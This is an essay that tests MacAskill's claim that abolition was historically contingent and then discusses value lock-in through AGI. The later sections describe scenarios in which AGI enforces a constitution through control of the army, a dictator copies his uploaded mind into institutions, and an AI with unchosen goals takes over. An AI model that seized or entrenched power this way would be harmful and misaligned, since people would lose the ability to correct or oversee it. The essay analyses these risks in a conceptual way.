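Haiti also exposes a gap in MacAskill's reply. Although it may be obvious why slaves resist, he still needs to explain why they won in Saint-Domingue after failing almost everywhere else. Brown's explanation on 80,000 Hours is that planters in the Americas ruled by terror and mutilated people who disobeyed, so most of the enslaved could hope at best to free themselves and their families. He thinks the Haitians succeeded in large part because of when they rebelled. If the monarchy in Paris had not collapsed, the uprising might have ended like the others.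 The Haitian case therefore supports MacAskill's view that abolition was not inevitable, but it gives moral entrepreneurs a much smaller role.

Haiti's influence abroad was mixed. In 1816 its president, Alexandre Pétion, armed Simón Bolívar on condition that he free the slaves in the lands he liberated, although Venezuela did not complete emancipation until 1854. Elsewhere the revolution frightened slaveholders, and planters in Cuba and Brazil grew more sugar to replace what Saint-Domingue no longer exported. No other slave society in the Americas fell to a revolt. Resistance could end slavery in one colony, but there is little sign that resistance alone would soon have produced a worldwide ban.

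The French law had a different weakness. The government adopted it during a war, partly to hold on to its colonies, and eight years later a new ruler restored slavery because he found it more useful. France did not abolish slavery for good until 1848. In Britain, by contrast, the antislavery lobby stayed active through decades of unfriendly governments.

### The northern states and the Civil War

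Several American states also acted against slavery before Britain had a campaign for them to copy. Vermont was first, with a ban in 1777. In 1780 Pennsylvania passed a gradual law under which children born to slaves from then on would be free at twenty-eight. In Massachusetts, two enslaved people, Elizabeth Freeman and Quock Walker, won their freedom in court, and by 1783 slavery there had lost its legal basis. Connecticut and Rhode Island passed gradual laws in 1784, three years before the London society formed.

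An essay on the History News Network argues that early American antislavery was a revolutionary change in moral perception, and criticizes historians for attributing it to economic forces, the unintended effects of white people's squabbles, or accident. The northern laws fit the idea of a change in moral perception, but they also fit Brown's account, because most of them came out of a war fought in the name of natural rights.

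Brown emphasizes the Revolution, but he thinks that some northern states, particularly Massachusetts, might have outlawed slaveholding without it. He also uses a distinction that goes back to the classicist Moses Finley, between slave societies, whose whole order rests on slavery, and societies with slaves, where slavery is legal but matters much less. Massachusetts was a society with slaves, so ending slavery there did not overturn the whole social order. Its courts' actions are therefore weak evidence of what Jamaica or South Carolina would have done.

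In the American South, slavery ended through war. The southern states seceded to protect slavery after Lincoln won the election of 1860, and Lincoln at first fought only to restore the Union. Slaves fled to the Union army in large numbers, which deprived the South of labour and made it harder for the Union government to avoid deciding whether to free them. In 1863 Lincoln proclaimed the slaves in rebel territory free, and about 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army. Britain stayed neutral, though British shipyards built warships for the South.

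In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Taken literally, this is wrong about Haiti, France in 1794, and Vermont, which was governing itself as an independent republic in 1777. But Brown was answering a question about the 1850s to the 1870s, and his claim is much more plausible for those decades. In 1850, for example, Royal Navy ships seized slave ships in Brazilian harbours, and Brazil banned the import of slaves the same year.

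The Civil War is harder to classify. British force did not free the American slaves, but American abolitionists had celebrated the British emancipation of 1833 and learned from the campaign that won it. Abolitionists everywhere could look to Britain after 1833, so if knowing about its example is enough to make a country's decision dependent on it, almost no later emancipation could count as independent. The claim that later emancipations depended on Britain's then becomes nearly impossible to refute.

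### How unlikely Brown thinks abolition was

Brown's statements about contingency differ in strength, and MacAskill's case looks better or worse depending on which one is quoted. In *Moral Capital*, Brown applied the phrase "a historical accident", which he later regretted, to the antislavery movement. On 80,000 Hours, he said that the changes leading to abolition of the slave trade and emancipation were "very unlikely", given the world of the eighteenth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he said that today's worldwide ban was not inevitable, but that he was not calling it unlikely or "highly contingent".

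Part of the difference comes from the events he had in mind. He considered the founding of a movement the least likely step. He told 80,000 Hours that once slavery became a regular subject of politics in Britain and the United States, some kind of crisis was going to come in both during the nineteenth century.

This does not remove the tension entirely. Suppose, for illustration, that a British movement had a 20 per cent chance of forming, and that a worldwide ban by 2000 was 90 per cent likely if it did. The chance of getting both the movement and the ban would then be 18 per cent. For the ban to be more likely than not overall, it would need a more than 40 per cent chance of happening if no British movement formed. So if Brown thinks that the movement was very unlikely but the ban was not, he should also think that slavery had a fair chance of ending in some other way. MacAskill's argument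 requires that chance to be low, and Brown does not estimate it.

Brown is also more cautious than MacAskill about how much longer slavery could have lasted. On 80,000 Hours he said that, without abolition and emancipation, it could have continued into the early twentieth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he said "well into the 20th century". Either would have kept millions more people in bondage, but MacAskill goes decades further by claiming that slavery could still be legal now.

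Brown gives two main reasons for calling the movement contingent. First, it had no precedent and was largely unimaginable beforehand. Second, it depended on circumstances peculiar to its time. The first reason is weak by itself, since inevitable events can also be unprecedented. Brown himself finds industrialisation less surprising than the end of slavery, though it was also new.

The second reason is better, but a defence of it has to account for the fact that organised antislavery took off in the same country as the Industrial Revolution and at roughly the same time. Brown rejects Williams's explanation for this, but told 80,000 Hours that how the two were connected is still unsettled. If he had to argue for a long-term economic cause, he would look to people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves. They gained influence as politics became more democratic,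 and many of them resented the slaveholders' privileges.

The historian Wyman-McCarthy accepts that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable and says that almost all current scholarship at least implies this. But he distinguishes Brown's emphasis on a contingent moment from MacAskill's emphasis on contingent choices. If the moment was decisive, a British victory over the American colonists might have prevented the movement no matter how hard anyone campaigned, while after the defeat several people could have led it. If the choices were decisive, Britain could have lost its colonies and still done nothing about the slave trade. The movement would be contingent in either case, but MacAskill's advice to imitate Lay depends on the choices having mattered, and Brown's evidence is stronger for the importance of the moment.

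### One wave of abolition

MacAskill's answer to Eltis relies on the absence of independent antislavery movements. But that absence may be because such movements are very rare, or because the first one spread too fast for others to start independently.

Farming began separately in several parts of the world, among people who had no contact with one another, but abolitionists in Philadelphia, London and Paris were exchanging pamphlets and visits in the 1780s. France might have produced an antislavery society independently in 1810, but we can't know, because Brissot had already founded one in 1788.

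A single wave of abolition is only weak evidence that antislavery movements rarely start, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that new movements start at random, on average once every fifty years somewhere in the world, and that each takes twenty years to spread everywhere. The chance that no second movement starts independently in that time is e^(−20/50), or about 67 per cent. If movements start only once every five hundred years on average, the chance is e^(−20/500), or about 96 per cent. A single wave is likely in both cases, so seeing one favours the rarer rate by only about 1.4 to 1.

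No general movement against slavery formed in the thousands of years before the eighteenth century, which is much better evidence that such movements are rare. If they had been starting every fifty years or so, such a long absence would be almost impossible. But the absence is weak evidence about the chances after 1750 if conditions had changed by then, as Eltis holds they had. The argument from a single wave therefore cannot settle the dispute with him, because its strength depends on whether he is right about the eighteenth century.

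Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggested looking at related moral causes instead. If many of them arose independently, they probably had a common source, and abolition would look less like luck. Brown was not sure what to say about this test, but much of what he said elsewhere in the interview suggests it would not work. The women's rights movement grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, and the Royal Navy turned against flogging partly because people had turned against whipping slaves. These causes were not independent of abolition, so we cannot use them to judge whether it would have happened anyway.

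A few movements come closer to being independent. In parts of West Africa, Islamic revivals tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders on the coast, although they were protecting fellow believers and did not oppose slavery itself. Even Brown, who puts so much weight on the Quakers' peculiarities, said that without the Quakers, the evangelicals' frustration with the planters might have led to the future we know by a different route.

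There may also have been more than one wave. Wyman-McCarthy notes that recent research has emphasised the diversity of the antislavery coalition, which suggests several overlapping movements. Pennsylvania's law, the London society and the uprising in Saint-Domingue came between 1780 and 1791. They involved different people using very different methods, but each owed something to the American or the French Revolution. Historians cannot rerun the century without those revolutions to see whether slower changes would have led to the same results later.

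## From contingent values to values locked in by AI

MacAskill discusses abolition mainly because of what it suggests about the future. If slavery could have stayed legal, he reasons, other values that seem settled could also have turned out differently, and the world's values can still change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, could stop such change by letting whoever is in power make their values permanent. The values people held when AGI arrived would then matter enormously.

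The history of slavery supports only the first step of this argument. It is good evidence that one great moral change could have come decades later, and weaker evidence that it might not have come by now. Extending this to other values means generalising from a single example. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2023) questions even that example. He finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened, because many people seem to have had the same ideas at about the same time in the campaigns for women's, gay and animal rights. Animal rights is a better comparison than women's rights, since the women's movement grew out of the antislavery campaign. Plant asks whether nobody else would really have thought of the ideas in Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975).

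Evidence about eighteenth-century Britain cannot show whether an AI could preserve a government's values for a million years.

### Whether values are still plastic

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools and sets. He thinks values tend to show "early plasticity, later rigidity", and that today's values have not yet set. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls these claims contentious.

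Slavery, once respectable to defend and now illegal everywhere, fits the pattern fairly well, though the worldwide ban is still recent. MacAskill's older example is Confucianism. According to *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*, it was fairly obscure until it became influential under the Han dynasty, and it stayed influential for over a thousand years. A review in What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials* re-examines seven econometric papers and finds moderate evidence that events and values affect people's descendants several generations later.

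All this suggests that values can last once they have taken hold. MacAskill has different reasons for thinking that the world's values are open now. According to Prospect, he argues that rival worldviews are still competing and that modern communications let people influence the whole world, whereas a Roman had no easy way to reach Han China. That is plausible, but it does not show that the competition will ever end. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, points out that technology has usually increased people's power to shape the world. If that continues, later generations will have more influence than we do, unless something stops them from using it.

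### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill assesses the long-term value of an action with a formula:

value = significance × persistence × contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) evaluates a "state of affairs", such as slavery being illegal, on three dimensions. Significance is the average value that the state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which it would not have existed without the action being assessed. One of MacAskill's examples in *What We Owe the Future* is the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo that died out 12,000 years ago. Their extinction is extremely persistent because they may be gone until the end of the universe.

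An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. It covers the 1,000 years after abolition and gives each year without legal slavery a value of 1. Without the campaign, slavery would have ended 50 years later, 200 years later or never, with the chances below. In the last column, the world's values also lock in at year 100, so slavery becomes permanent if it is still legal then.

| Without the campaign, slavery ends | Chance | Expected years lost | Expected years lost with lock-in at year 100 |
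|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years later | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 200 years later | 30% | 60 | 300 |
| Never | 20% | 200 | 200 |
| Total | | 285 | 525 |

Without lock-in, the contingency of abolition is 285/1,000, or 0.285, and the campaign's value is 1 × 1,000 × 0.285 = 285. Most of this value comes from the 20 per cent chance that slavery never ends, which is the number historians are least able to estimate. The contingency would also be 0.285 if slavery had been certain to end 285 years later. It therefore doesn't show whether abolition was inevitable, which matters to MacAskill's case.

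With lock-in, the contingency rises to 0.525. The whole increase comes from the 200-year delay, which becomes permanent because values lock in before it ends.

### Abolition as a longtermist achievement

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Kelsey Piper, reviewing MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* for the magazine Asterisk, accepts that slavery could have lasted decades or centuries longer. But she finds it hard to count abolition as a longtermist achievement, because the people who benefited were mostly the enslaved and their children and grandchildren. Plant quantifies the same objection. Even on the generous assumption that the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, abolition's contingency would be only 0.0003 over the million years MacAskill has in mind.

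Lock-in could change this result. Plant's 300-year delay would move the British emancipation act from 1833 to 2133. If AGI fixed the world's values in 2100, while slavery was still legal, the delay would become permanent.

But lock-in could have made slavery permanent only if slavery had lasted about two centuries longer than it did in the British Empire, and the historical evidence that it could have lasted that long is weak. Brown guesses that slavery could have continued "well into the 20th century", which would still have left time to abolish it before any AGI. A late abolition might have left the world less egalitarian when AGI arrived, but that is a much vaguer effect than permanent slavery.

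Piper says that without lock-in there is little longtermist case for trying to change people's values. She disagrees with MacAskill about AI. He thinks people will probably be able to give AI systems the goals they choose, and worries that they will choose badly. In a footnote he puts the chance of losing control to AI this century at around 3 per cent. Piper thinks it more likely that people will fail to set the goals at all. If an AI with goals that nobody chose took over, it would matter much less whether the society that built it had outlawed slavery.

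If lock-in at year 100 has only a 10 per cent chance in the worked example, the expected loss over 1,000 years is 0.9 × 285 + 0.1 × 525 = 309 years, only 24 years more than without lock-in. Over a million years, however, the same 10 per cent chance adds about 30,000 years to the expected loss. The longer the period, the more the answer depends on a probability that nobody can estimate from past cases. Jakob warns that good data are hard to get when unlikely outcomes dominate a calculation.

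Plant suspects special pleading, since people always seem to think their own time is special. He notes that MacAskill himself has argued against the idea that we live at the most pivotal moment in history. The best answer would be a specific account of how AGI could lock in values when no earlier invention has done so.

### How AGI could make values permanent

MacAskill gives such an account in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research nonprofit where he now works. He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from "a much-reduced subset of the original possibilities" and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

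This definition allows values to keep changing after a lock-in, as long as they stay within the narrower range. It is therefore looser than the one in MacAskill's book, where a single value system persists for an extremely long time. MacAskill now prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be. One reason is that "lock-in" suggests nobody can escape, whereas rulers might be free to change course but never want to.

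MacAskill argues that values changed so much in the past because powerful people died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not make institutions follow their wishes after death. AGI could remove all these limits.

The most detailed mechanism is an institution that AGI enforces. A dominant government would write a constitution, train an AGI with the goal of enforcing it, and give the AGI control of the police and the army. The government would keep copies of the original AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The comparison is more alarming than he makes it sound, because the constitution they helped create protected slavery, and Americans removed that protection only after a civil war.

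Very long lives would have a similar effect. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Rulers might also design their successors and subjects. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AIs, and the people who make them could choose the AIs' preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to approve of the regime. Slaveholders ruled by terror and could not design the people they enslaved to approve of slavery.

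Finally, people might edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, and others might do something similar under social pressure. A campaign like the British abolitionists', which got people to act on doubts they already had, could not win over people who had removed those doubts from their minds.

AGI could also reduce the shocks that have upset earlier rulers. The British abolition campaign benefited from a lost war and a prime minister's death. A government with superintelligent advisers might foresee more of its problems, and would face no foreign rival if it dominated the world. Even if no country dominated, each could keep what it had indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack.

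A government could secure its power for ever in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who are safe for ten years and use that time to make themselves safe for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI taking over. He does not derive this figure from a model. As historical evidence, he notes that rulers often try to entrench their values. The Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and their religion had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But he also cites a failed attempt by Mary I of England, who burned Protestants a few years before Elizabeth I executed Catholics. Whether AGI would give rulers the lasting control they want depends on the technology.

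In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his own argument about AI, acknowledging that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* is such a report, and argues that AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. But it is mainly about whether lock-in would be feasible, and lock-in may never happen even if it is.

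The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has asked whether the case for improving the future's values depends on significant confidence that lock-in will happen soon. In the worked example, even a 10 per cent chance of lock-in had a large effect over a million years, which suggests that the case depends on lock-in but does not require much confidence in it. However, the 10 per cent figure was invented, and a real estimate would need support.

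### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of MacAskill's book but not with its account of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he objects that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values within one lifetime. Software also stops working properly as the systems around it change, even though it does not age as people do.

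This is a good objection to relying on immortality alone. MacAskill's later essay partly answers it, because reloading a stored original is meant to catch this kind of drift. A firm can't do the same, since it has no perfect copy of its founder to consult. But the original AGI would have to apply old instructions to situations that nobody had imagined when writing them, and whoever controlled the system would have to keep wanting to obey the result. Hanson also doubts that one power would take over. He thinks MacAskill's prediction comes close to being supported only if a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, which he considers unlikely.

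Hanson's other main objection is to MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill would like humanity to go through a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He also suggests rules to stop any one country from becoming too dominant. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect the reflection and limit competition could itself cause lock-in.

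MacAskill recognises part of this problem. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Naming the paradox does not solve it, and abolition shows why it is hard to solve. Britain used its naval power to push other countries into ending the slave trade, and most people today are glad that it did, but a country with that much power could have spread worse values just as effectively.

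MacAskill's recent proposals partly answer the objection. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he hopes for a society that can steer itself towards a good future without first deciding what that future is. Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, reports that MacAskill wants power spread widely and would prefer that a coalition of democracies, rather than a single country, build superintelligence. A coalition is less likely to fall under one dictator's control, though its members could still agree to exclude everyone else.

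Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that MacAskill's movement presumes to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. He says that wanting the future to be open-minded and morally exploratory is different from tolerating people who are neither. He also finds it odd that MacAskill writes so little about conscience when his main example of a successful reformer, Benjamin Lay, appealed to it.

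### Whether past progress predicts agreement

Lock-in would be much less worrying if people were going to agree on good values first. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that past moral progress is only weak evidence that people will eventually agree on what is good and want to promote it. If they are right, the end of slavery is only a weak reason to expect such agreement.

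We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally looks like moral progress. We can also easily overlook what has become worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and people now kill some 200 million chickens a day.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think there are several possible explanations for the growing agreement on liberal values, and that none of them gives reason to expect further progress. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and different values might easily have spread instead, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. Countries may have conformed to avoid conflict and make trade easier, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think some did when they gave up slavery under British pressure. Or liberal values may suit industrial societies, in which case they could lose their advantage once AGI makes human labour economically worthless.

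If Eltis is right that markets and wage labour made abolition likely, then it was less contingent than MacAskill thinks. But those causes might disappear in an economy run by AI, so the worry about AGI can hold even if abolition was nearly inevitable under nineteenth-century conditions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that much past progress happened because mistreated groups stood up for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy serving people, even if their servitude was wrong. The history of slavery supports this argument well. Slave revolts and escapes created pressure that a society would not feel if it designed its servants never to resist.

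### The character of AI systems

In 2026 MacAskill turned to a more immediate way of influencing the future, the character that companies give their AI systems. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines character as the stable dispositions that shape how an AI behaves in ethically significant situations. If a general asked an AI to build a regiment loyal only to him, one AI might carry out the order, while another might refuse and report him. In 1991 the commanders of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering, and the coup collapsed. An army of obedient machines would remove this check on people trying to seize power.

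They argue that today's choices could have lasting effects, since the public does not yet have firm expectations of AI. People might come to expect AI systems to have ethical commitments, or to see them purely as tools, and companies would then build what people expected. Each generation of AI will also help develop the next. If this influence reached superintelligence, they write, drafting an AI's constitution would be "like writing instructions to god".

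The main counterargument, which MacAskill and Davidson take seriously, is that competition will erase the effects of these choices. Companies will build what customers, governments and armies want, and users will find ways around anything they dislike. They reply that leading companies' models already differ in character, and that markets put little pressure on how an AI behaves in rare situations such as a constitutional crisis. This is a reasonable case for effects that last through the development of AGI, but a case for effects that last a million years would again need something like the mechanisms of lock-in.

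Wiblin put two other objections to MacAskill in the 80,000 Hours interview. The first is that many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against an agenda of making them better people. The second is that an AI that only follows instructions might be safer, because it would have no goals of its own that could lead it to seek power. MacAskill called the second a great argument but said he was not sure whether it works. He replied that AI systems learn from text written by people with goals, so an AI trained to have none might pick up a random one. He also said that training an AI to obey any order might give it the personality of a psychopath. He regards the matter as an empirical question.

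MacAskill would give AI systems some concern for society and perhaps a broad, "very uncontroversial" idea of a good outcome, but he does not want them to promote a particular moral theory. The history of abolition suggests a problem with this. In 1750 an uncontroversial idea of a good outcome would have allowed slavery, and an AI adviser that shared it might have told Philadelphia's Quakers to ignore Benjamin Lay. MacAskill's other suggestion, that AI systems should help people reflect on their values, offers more protection against such mistakes. But he and Moorhouse suspect that most people would not want to act on the conclusions of their more reflective selves.
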